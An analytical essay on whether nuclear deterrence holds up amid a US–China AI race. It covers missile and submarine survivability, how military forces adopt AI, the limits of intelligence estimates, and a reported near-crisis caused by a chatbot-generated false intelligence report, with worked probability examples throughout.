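In a 2009 study, the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus estimated that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller explained in a 2013 online article that a computational error had inflated his estimate by a factor of several million. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they tried to reproduce the finding and, using more suitable methods, found no statistically significant difference.

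They also pointed out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other. Most are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers would be extremely destructive.

But nuclear weapons could still have an effect even if the result is statistically insignificant. Suppose similar pairs of states without nuclear weapons fight one war per 2,000 years of observation on average, and the data contain 1,000 years of observation for nuclear pairs. If nuclear weapons had no effect, we would expect half a war among the nuclear pairs, with about a 61% chance of seeing none. The absence of war would therefore be poor evidence of whether nuclear weapons prevent war.

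### The stability-instability paradox

Two states that feel safe from nuclear war may be more willing to fight smaller wars. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. In the earlier example of a limited attack, a weak state could gain 44 by seizing a strip of land, more than the 40 it got from peace. Suppose nuclear war would cost it 1,000. If the attack has a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, it is worth only 34, so the state keeps the peace. If both sides are so sure of mutual destruction that the chance is only 0.1%, the attack is worth 43, so the state goes ahead.

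The evidence is mixed on the stability-instability paradox, the idea that nuclear stability makes lower-level conflict more likely. Kroenig and Trager (2015) found in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with substantially more conventional conflict. Bell and Miller found little sign of the paradox once they accounted for how often the two states had clashed before both had nuclear weapons. Atwell and Logan (2026) argue in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that earlier studies missed indirect conflict, and they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. Nuclear states may therefore compete through other countries' wars without fighting each other more often.

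The Kargil war of 1999 looks like a clear example of the paradox. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil. India fought to retake the positions but ordered its forces not to cross the line. Pakistan agreed to withdraw in July, under American pressure.

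The limited attack and India's restraint both fit the theory. But India and Pakistan had already fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, when neither had the bomb, so Pakistan may not have needed nuclear protection to try again. India also had a diplomatic reason for restraint, because it wanted other governments to blame Pakistan.

The stability of the nuclear balance is also doubtful. Both arsenals were new and small, and it was unclear which was larger. According to Higgins and colleagues, American intelligence analyses after the 1998 tests suggested that existing estimates had overstated India's arsenal and understated Pakistan's. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur has argued that the danger of escalation helped Pakistan by discouraging a larger Indian counterattack and bringing in outside mediators. If so, Pakistan acted because nuclear war seemed possible, which is almost the opposite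 of the paradox. Kargil shows that two nuclear states can fight a limited war, but it is weak evidence that a secure balance makes such wars more likely.

### Can a state ever be sure of retaliating?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that a survivable arsenal is hard to build and that a rival's new technology can make it vulnerable again. States therefore have good reason to keep competing even after each appears able to destroy the other.

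They had estimated in 2017 that greater accuracy had raised an American submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened missile silo from about 9% in 1985 to about 80%. If an attacker aims two such warheads at each of 100 silos, and their chances are independent, about 83 missiles survive at the 1985 accuracy and only four at the 2017 accuracy, even though the ratio of arsenals is the same. Better sensors could also threaten hidden weapons by raising d, and AI might help an attacker interpret what the sensors detect.

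The defender can respond, however. If it moves half of its 100 missiles onto mobile launchers, and the attacker can find and destroy only 16% of those, about 44 survive instead of four. Jervis relies on this kind of response when he argues, in a passage quoted on the blog *Variable MADness*, that each superpower could use its own resources to deny the other any lasting advantage. The blog points out that this depends on the distribution of power as well as on nuclear technology. The Soviet Union could afford to respond to American improvements, but a much poorer state might not keep up. A wide economic or technological gap could therefore matter even when the ratio of warheads does not, because it could eventually reduce R below the level that deters.

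China's recent behaviour fits either side of this debate. According to Sukin, its arsenal grew by 17% in 2022 and it was building hundreds of new missile silos, though the United States still had almost 18 times as many warheads. China may have decided that its small force was no longer sure to survive, as Lieber and Press would expect, but China's ability to respond also supports Jervis. China may instead want more freedom to use force over Taiwan, in which case its own survival is not the main reason for the build-up.

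Even if a state can make its rival's nuclear forces less survivable, that doesn't mean it should. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, reject the claim that the United States needs superiority to compel other nuclear states. Debs (2026), in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, uses a model in which the nuclear balance does matter militarily, but finds that greater nuclear capability clearly improves a state's security only in narrow circumstances. If the added capability makes striking first more attractive, it may win the state better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster. A rival that fears losing its weapons may prepare to launch them on the first warning of an attack, and the warning could be false.

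## How does a lead in AI become a military gap, and can a rival see it?

An AI capability gap between two states can mean three things. One state's companies may have better models, the trained programs behind chatbots and other AI systems. The state may have more of the computing power needed to train and run those models. Or its armed forces may make better use of AI. Only the gap in military use directly changes how a war would go, and it may not favour the state with the better models.

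### How far behind are China's models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months ago the best American models did as well on tests as the best Chinese models do now. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China is about six and a half months behind by this measure, across dozens of tests.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which have obvious military uses. In May the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones, which their developers keep on their own servers. The gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because most leading Chinese companies release their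 best models openly but some American companies publish open models too. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from April 2026, gives a lower figure of two to three months.

A single impressive model is a poor guide to the trend. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released new models. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that researchers in China say they still trail American labs by months or more.

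None of these figures measures how much better the leading model is. A six-month-old model is almost as good as the newest one when AI is improving slowly, but if progress is fast, it may fail at tasks that the newest one does easily.

### What computing power adds

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. A state with more computing power can run more copies of a model and get better work out of each copy. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), explains that a model can do many tasks only if it has enough computing power to reason about them for longer. Two states with equally good models could therefore get very different results.

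The ratio of 16 to 1 covers all AI computing, most of which serves ordinary customers. If the United States gave 2% of its computing power to military work and China gave 32%, the two armed forces would have the same amount. Some military jobs also eventually stop benefiting from more computing power. A state that can analyse every satellite image within minutes of receiving it gains little from being able to analyse each one 16 times. Pruet and colleagues list it as an open question whether computing power will become a decisive resource for nations.

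### From a model to a fighting force

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. High costs favour rich states. But if the innovation requires new kinds of units, careers and tactics, an established military power may adopt it more slowly than a newcomer. The British navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the Japanese and American navies did more to make it their main striking force.

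In a 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a particular weapon. He argued that if military AI stays close to what companies sell, rivals can adopt it quickly and the first state to use it gains little. If it needs a lot of specialised work, the first state could stay ahead for longer.

Many of the national security officials Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption would be the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone with a wired jaw at a feast.

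To turn a lead in AI into a military gap, a country's armed forces first need access to the technology. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the American company Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company. But The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that American forces used the company's tools in a major air attack on Iran within hours of President Trump announcing the ban. This suggests that a military cannot easily stop using software it relies on.

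Engineers then have to connect the model to military networks and give it reliable data, and officers have to learn when to trust it. Once this work is done, AI can help forces strike many targets quickly. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that in the war with Iran, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But mistakes are still possible. According to preliminary findings that sources described to CNN, American commanders created coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show a school at the site. A better model with only the same outdated intelligence would not have fixed this.

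Armed forces also need contracts to buy the software and a doctrine for using it. The Cipher Brief's *The AI We Cannot Deploy* (2026) argues that the United States is spending far more than its rivals can but has not written the doctrine for using what it buys. The same outlet's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* claims that China can put its technology companies to work for its military tomorrow, while the United States must pass a bill first. That overstates the difference, since American forces have already used commercial AI in a war. China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have had far fewer chances to learn which systems work in combat.

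The same article calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. But slow adoption does not remove a lead if both sides are equally slow. Let g be the leader's advantage in models, a the time its forces take to adopt a new model, and b the time the rival's forces take, all in months. The leader's advantage in the field is

g + b − a

The table shows the result when the leader's models are six months ahead.

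| Leader's adoption time | Rival's adoption time | Gap in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 36 months | Leader 6 months ahead |
| 36 months | 24 months | Rival 6 months ahead |
| 24 months | 36 months | Leader 18 months ahead |

A modest difference in adoption times can therefore matter more than the whole gap in models. This is the sound part of the article's argument. But adoption times may shrink. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, quotes a Pentagon instruction from January that military systems must let components be replaced "at commercial velocity". If both armed forces learned to install new models within weeks, their adoption times could differ by only weeks, and the gap in models would matter more.

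### Could a lead of months grow quickly?

The strongest reason to take a short lead seriously is that AI may come to do much of the research that improves AI. Suppose two labs improve their models at the same pace, with one six months ahead, and that once a lab's models reach a certain level, its research goes five times as fast. The leader reaches that level first and, over the next six months, makes as much progress as it used to make in 30. By the time the rival reaches the level, the gap in capability is five times as large as before. The lead as usually measured would still be six months, because the leader reached the rival's current level six months earlier.

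The lead in months also grows if the rival's research speeds up less, perhaps because the rival has fewer chips to run automated researchers. Pruet and colleagues mention two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, which examine how even a small initial lead could give a country a decisive advantage in this way. The extreme form is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival.

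Military science might also speed up. If AI made it ten times faster, six months of research would achieve what used to take five years. But Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including Fearon, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A lab might design a much better missile in a week, but a factory would still have to build it and soldiers would have to learn to use it.

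This objection is convincing for ships, aircraft and missiles, but much weaker for cyberattacks, intelligence analysis and military planning, where a new model could be useful almost as soon as it is installed. A sudden lead in AI would therefore probably first improve a state's knowledge of its rival and its ability to attack the rival's computers, and only years later improve the number and quality of its weapons.

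The state that builds the most advanced AI first may not end up stronger than its rival. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how either the United States or China might gain or lose power as artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people) develops.

### Why a rival cannot simply count

American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in 1960, but photographs helped to correct the estimate the following year because launchers occupy physical sites that can be photographed. An AI model is harder to observe because it is a file that its owner can copy on to thousands of machines. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show which programs are running inside it.

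Judging a country's AI capability by its chips and data centres can also lead a rival to underestimate or overestimate it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less infrastructure than leading American models required, partly through better algorithms. In another of the article's examples, American officials could see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

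Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough. If it is, they have a 90% chance of seeing it stockpile chips, and if it isn't, they still have a 30% chance. When they do see a stockpile, the probability of a breakthrough rises to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.25

The analysts should be more worried than before, but there is still a 75% chance that the chips are for something else.

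Test scores are more direct evidence, but they measure performance on set problems, not against an enemy who jams communications and plants false data. They also cover only the models that testers can use. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed in the Cipher Brief article on military adoption, says that China operates models it has not released. American labs can also keep their best systems private. The true gap could therefore be smaller or larger than it appears in public comparisons.

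A lead can also shrink through copying. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can copy the publicly released models on which military systems depend, without breaking into military networks. A speaker in Stanford FSI's published discussion *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* notes that a developer relying on distillation alone stays behind the most advanced models. Stealing the model itself could close the gap at once, perhaps without the victim noticing.

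A rival can see some signs that a military is adopting AI. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) cites a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. The requests are useful evidence of what the Chinese military wants, but they do not show that anyone delivered the systems or that the systems work.

### How this affects estimates of who would win

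Both sides seem to agree that American models are ahead, so they are more likely to disagree about how much that lead would help in a war. Suppose two states are equally strong without AI, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If each believes that AI makes its own forces three times as effective and does nothing for its rival's, each puts its chance of winning at 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The two estimates add up to 1.50, which is 0.50 too high because the two chances must add up to 1.

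Suppose two states would lose a combined 0.40 of the prize's value by going to war. In the bargaining model, no deal is possible if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.40. If the states were otherwise equal and each believed only that AI had doubled its own strength, each would estimate its chance at about 0.67. The estimates would add up to about 1.33, so a deal would still be possible.

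A state with a real advantage may find it hard to correct a rival's underestimate of it without weakening that advantage. For instance, if the state released a powerful model as proof, the rival could test the model but could also use its outputs to train a model of its own.

A cautious leader who cannot tell what a rival's AI systems do may assume the worst and hold back, so uncertainty about AI does not always make war more likely. The danger of war is greatest when each government knows its own successes in detail and assumes that its rival's secret projects have achieved little.

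### Is the fear of Chinese AI another missile gap?

In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Just Security, 6 October 2026), Vagle rejects the argument that China will win the AI race if the United States slows its own development. He thinks this argument rests on a misreading of China's capabilities.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* provides evidence that Americans can mistake China's resources for finished capabilities. China's electricity supply, which Americans often point to, is about twice as large as their own, but the extra electricity is of limited use because China has too few advanced chips. Americans also point to China's many engineers, but much Chinese AI talent stays in the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. American analysts made a similar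 mistake when they forecast Soviet missile numbers from factory output.

Some of the loudest warnings today come from organisations that stand to gain from them, as the Air Force did from its missile forecasts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American AI firms have used the idea of a race with China to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation. Their claims may still be true, but the firms' stake in them is a reason to check them.

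Outsiders can check China's AI capability more directly than Americans could check the Soviet missile force in 1960, because anyone can download and test the best open Chinese models. An estimate that China is six months behind might be off by several months, but most of the missiles that Americans feared did not exist, and the joint forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

The best reply to Vagle is that a rival can become dangerous while it is still behind. The same speaker in the Stanford FSI discussion argues that Chinese models become a concern once they pass certain thresholds of absolute capability, even if the United States keeps a six-to-nine-month lead. A model that can help shut down a power grid is a threat even if the attacker's rival has a better one. Jervis made much the same point about nuclear weapons.

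This reply is persuasive about the danger, but it does less to justify racing. If China reaches each threshold six months after the United States, the lead gives Americans six months to strengthen their defences. A larger lead would give them more time, but China would still get the capability. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer.

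Washington could also be focusing on the wrong gap. A Foreign Policy article, summarised in Russian in Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, also makes the missile-gap comparison, but argues that China measures success by how widely its economy uses AI. A Chinese plan from August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, though it is unclear what the percentage means. If the article is right, Americans could be exaggerating China's chance of building the best model while underestimating how well it will use slightly worse ones. The missile-gap comparison therefore gives them more reason not to panic about models than to be confident about military use, for which there are no comparable public figures.

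### When AI helps to make the estimate

AI can also make some military forces easier for rival governments to see. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) describes private Chinese companies that used AI to analyse satellite images and public data, then published details of American troop and equipment movements. A government with such tools may be less likely to misjudge how many forces its rival has in a region.

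But AI can also produce false intelligence. In the best-known case, a false intelligence report circulated across the American military during the war with Iran in spring 2026. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

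The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error.

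All of this comes from CNN's anonymous sources, and the many later articles repeat CNN's story without independently confirming it. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The later articles differ on whether the same source said that the report "almost started a war" and that it was "entirely false".

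A boarding would have caused a serious crisis but might well not have led to war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting. American intelligence made that mistake without a chatbot, so this kind of error did not begin with AI.

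AI may make such mistakes harder to catch. In the 2026 case, the second use of AI made a chatbot's guess look like an ordinary intelligence report, so readers had less reason to doubt it. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, CNN's sources also said that AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster, that younger analysts were more likely to trust it, and that the government had no single standard for verifying AI output.

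Faster work can let more errors through even if AI is as accurate as the people it helps. Suppose an office writes 50 reports a week, and on average one contains a serious error. Senior staff can check all 50, so they should catch it. If AI lets the office write 200 reports a week with the same error rate, about four will contain serious errors. Staff can still check only 50, so about three of those errors will reach commanders unchecked.

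## Could an AI lead make a nuclear state doubt that it can retaliate?

An AI lead would threaten a nuclear-armed rival most directly if it endangered the weapons the rival needs to retaliate. Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead could make a disarming strike on a rival's nuclear forces a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s. Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a visible gap need not cause war, takes the opposite view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks nuclear states will remain vulnerable to each other however capable AI becomes.

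In the retaliation formula, AI could raise the chance that an attacker locates or destroys each weapon and lower the chance that a surviving weapon reaches its target.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks, which can be driven out of their bases and hidden. AI could search far more satellite images than human analysts and find a launcher before it moves again. Pimpale also expects AI to make radar satellites much cheaper. Radar works at night and through cloud, so enough of these satellites could watch a country almost continuously.

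Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 0.9 chance of destroying any that it locates. Raising the chance of locating each launcher from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected number of survivors from 55 to 19, and raising it to 0.99 cuts the number to about 11. The figures are illustrative, but they show that better searching can only help up to a point. Even if the attacker located every launcher, an average of ten would survive.

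The defender can respond with decoys. Suppose it adds 300 dummies to its 100 real launchers, and the attacker, which cannot tell them apart, has 200 warheads. Even if the attacker locates 99% of the 400 objects, it can fire at only half of them, so about 55 real launchers survive, as many as when it could find only half the launchers. The attacker might use AI to recognise the dummies, but the defender can also use AI to design better ones.

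In peacetime, an attacker may not need AI. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations. A surprise attack on 100 launchers in garrison would leave about ten intact. Moving the launchers out before an attack would protect them better than almost any new technology, though a rival might mistake the move for preparation to attack.

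### Would 11 launchers be enough?

Eleven nuclear warheads could kill millions of people. McNamara's standard for assured destruction required 100 to 200, but Bundy thought the prospect of losing one city would deter a leader. Mao's view was closer to Bundy's. He told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*).

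In the earlier example, an attack was worth 70 before retaliation, peace was worth 40, and each arriving warhead reduced the attack's value by 10. Eleven warheads would reduce it to −40, well below the value of peace, so they would deter the attack. If the attacker's leader counted each warhead as a loss of only 2, the attack would still be worth 48, more than peace, and 11 warheads would not deter it.

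The attacker also can't be sure that exactly 11 launchers will survive. If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', the chance that two or fewer survive is less than 1 in 1,000. Survival probably isn't independent, because camouflage that hides one launcher from the attacker's software may hide others too. An attacker that has a 95% chance of locating 99% of the launchers, but would otherwise locate only half, has to accept a 1-in-20 risk that about 55 will survive.

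### Tracking submarines

AI could help pick a submarine's faint traces out of noisy data, and it could steer underwater drones to follow the submarine once it is found. But seawater blocks radar, so satellites have to rely on disturbances at the surface, which appear only in certain conditions. Lasers can reach some way below the surface, but only in clear weather. Even Pimpale thinks satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, and that drones would have to track them continuously. Drones cannot yet operate alone well enough to do that.

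The attacker has to find every submarine, since each can carry dozens of warheads. If five are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, there is a 41% chance that at least one survives. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 99%, the chance that at least one survives is still about 5%. The defender can also move its patrols. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow them.

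China's submarines have had a more basic problem, the limited range of their missiles. From waters near China, the JL-2 could reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. On 6 July 2026 China tested a missile that flew more than 7,200 kilometres, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues believe was a JL-2 (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). The Pentagon estimates that China has already replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. This reduces the need for Chinese submarines to sail into waters where American forces can hunt them more easily.

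### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence is much more useful after a successful first strike than before one. Pimpale puts current American defences at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. The table shows how they would perform against the surviving launchers in the earlier example, assuming that each launcher fires one missile with one warhead and no decoys, and that interceptors succeed or fail independently.

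| Chance of locating each launcher | Expected survivors | Expected warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 0.5 |

The defender has less than one interceptor per missile against 55 incoming missiles but four per missile against 11, and the chance that at least one missile gets through then falls to about 37%. Better searching and missile defence could therefore undermine deterrence together, although neither could do so alone.

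The weak point in this calculation is the assumption about decoys. If each missile released three convincing decoys, 11 missiles would present 44 targets, and about five warheads would get through. AI could help to tell warheads from decoys, and Pimpale imagines that cheap manufacturing could make it possible to put around 100,000 interceptors in orbit. But the retaliating state can add more decoys or use missiles that change course in flight. It can also use other weapons, and Fearon gives the example of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia developed partly out of concern about American missile defence.

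### Disrupting command systems

An attacker could also try to stop surviving weapons from receiving the order to fire. AI could speed up the search for flaws in the software that carries warnings and orders. Pimpale cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that can discover such flaws, but doubts that anyone could hack a country's warning system outright. He instead expects cyberattacks to confuse operators, delay them or make them less sure of what they see.

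The main protection for command systems is to keep them off outside networks. Some orders still have to travel by radio, but Fearon thinks strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect them. He adds that an attacker could probably disable a command system only temporarily, and so would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

Even a failed intrusion could be dangerous. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

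### Making weapons cheaper to build

Pimpale's main argument is about cost. He thinks a disarming strike is already physically possible, but the satellites, drones and interceptors would be far too expensive. He compares what each side must spend to counter the other's weapons. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, the defender is at a disadvantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the advantage shifts to the defender.

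However, Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. In his example, that would only cut the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

His own figures suggest that even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales take 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% goes to making and launching the products. If AI made all the research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove about two-thirds to four-fifths of the production cost.

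Pimpale's partial reply is that production costs also include a lot of engineering work. The instrument a satellite uses to find its orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Cheaper design and testing could greatly reduce such prices, but factories, fuel and launches would still cost money.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would still need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival, and he puts the current American lead at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States could disarm it. His scenario therefore requires a much longer lead, which he thinks could develop as AI speeds up AI research. He accepts, though, that the pace of physical experiments would eventually limit progress in weapons.

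A defender may also be slow to adapt its nuclear forces. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. They doubt that programmes this slow could keep up with an opponent whose AI kept finding new weaknesses. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, but admit that this could start an arms race.

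### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that many of the researchers worry about American forces using AI to detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could shorten the American decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

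The 90 seconds come from a hypothetical scenario, not a measurement of any American system, and cover only the decision. Suppose the decision used to take 20 minutes and a missile needs another ten to arrive. Cutting the decision to 90 seconds reduces the total from 30 minutes to 11.5. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could still travel almost eight kilometres in that time, compared with 20 before. This would make escape harder, but the attacker would still have to follow the launcher or guess where it was going.

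In UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the review, former State Department analyst Gerald Brown similarly says China worries that the United States could strike as soon as a weapon left its hiding place or began to move. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said China had to consider whether, in an extreme case, the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precise strikes and missile defence to weaken China's retaliation. This worry is reasonable, since the three together are much more dangerous than any one alone.

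These are researchers' fears. As La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) points out, the review does not show that American AI can already locate China's missiles, and it includes no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers may also have reason to stress a threat that would justify more money for their projects. But American officials have given them some grounds for concern. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who led the command in charge of American nuclear forces, said the command was exploring all possible technologies to modernise nuclear command and control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* reports that he saw AI as a way to improve decisions and also called for research into the risks.

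The review cites an estimate that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, while Kristensen and colleagues had put the number at about 600 in July. Many analysts expect it to reach roughly 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each deploy some 1,800 warheads, but China's 620 is its whole military stockpile. Clubic puts the equivalent stockpiles at 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia, so the United States has about six times as many warheads as China.

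AI cannot have started China's nuclear build-up. Zhang finds that Chinese leaders decided the size of the new force during military reforms in 2015–16, well before today's AI models existed. He thinks they were mainly worried about American counterforce weapons and missile defences. If he is right, AI adds to a fear that China already had.

### Could an attacker ever be confident enough?

Fearon's strongest argument is that nobody could test a disarming strike in advance. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work the first time. If an attack depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance of complete success would be about 37%. AI could run better simulations, but leaders would have no real attacks to check them against.

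Pimpale can reply that not every part of the attack has to work, because backup systems would help and missile defence could intercept a few surviving missiles. But a leader would then have to trust an untested defence to make up for the failures of an untested attack, and could lose cities if it didn't.

Fearon also disputes how much political power an AI lead would bring. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one by accepting more risk. AI could make a country vastly richer without making it safe to invade North Korea. Pimpale expects a state that can disarm its rivals to have enormous bargaining power, but that power depends on the rivals believing it can disarm them.

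Fearon is more convincing about whether a leader would deliberately start a nuclear war because of an AI lead. His case is weaker if the defender is poor, slow to react or careless about protecting its forces, because then the countermeasures he describes may not be in place. In the 80000_Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), the two analysts reach a similar conclusion, which the title qualifies with "probably".

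### When belief is enough

Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A state that wrongly thought a rival could disarm it would have the same reasons to respond as one that was right. Fearon and Pimpale disagree about whether AI can make a disarming strike work, but both expect fear of such a strike to push states into arms races and other dangerous measures.

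Some responses make a state safer without much danger to anyone else, such as hiding its weapons better or adding decoys. A state can also build more weapons, as China has done with about 320 new missile silos. Using AI to search for silos adds little to the threat against them, because their positions are already known. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each new silo would need 640 warheads, more than a third of the number the United States has deployed. But a rival may see the new weapons as preparation for an attack and build more of its own.

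Launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands, can increase expected retaliation much faster. Suppose an attack would destroy 95 of 100 missiles in silos. If leaders have a 70% chance of receiving the warning and firing in time, the average number of missiles they can use rises from 5 to about 72. According to the US Defense Department, China has begun building this capability. Launching on warning is compatible with China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first, provided the warning is correct.

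In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that several American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every five years and a 1% chance of mistaking each for a real attack. Over 50 years, the chance of an accidental nuclear launch is about 10%. If fear of a faster enemy leaves less time for checking and the chance of mistaking each alarm for an attack rises to 5%, the chance of an accidental launch over the same period rises to about 40%.

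A government that fears losing contact with its forces could also let local commanders fire without an order from the capital. An attack on the command system would then no longer prevent retaliation, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

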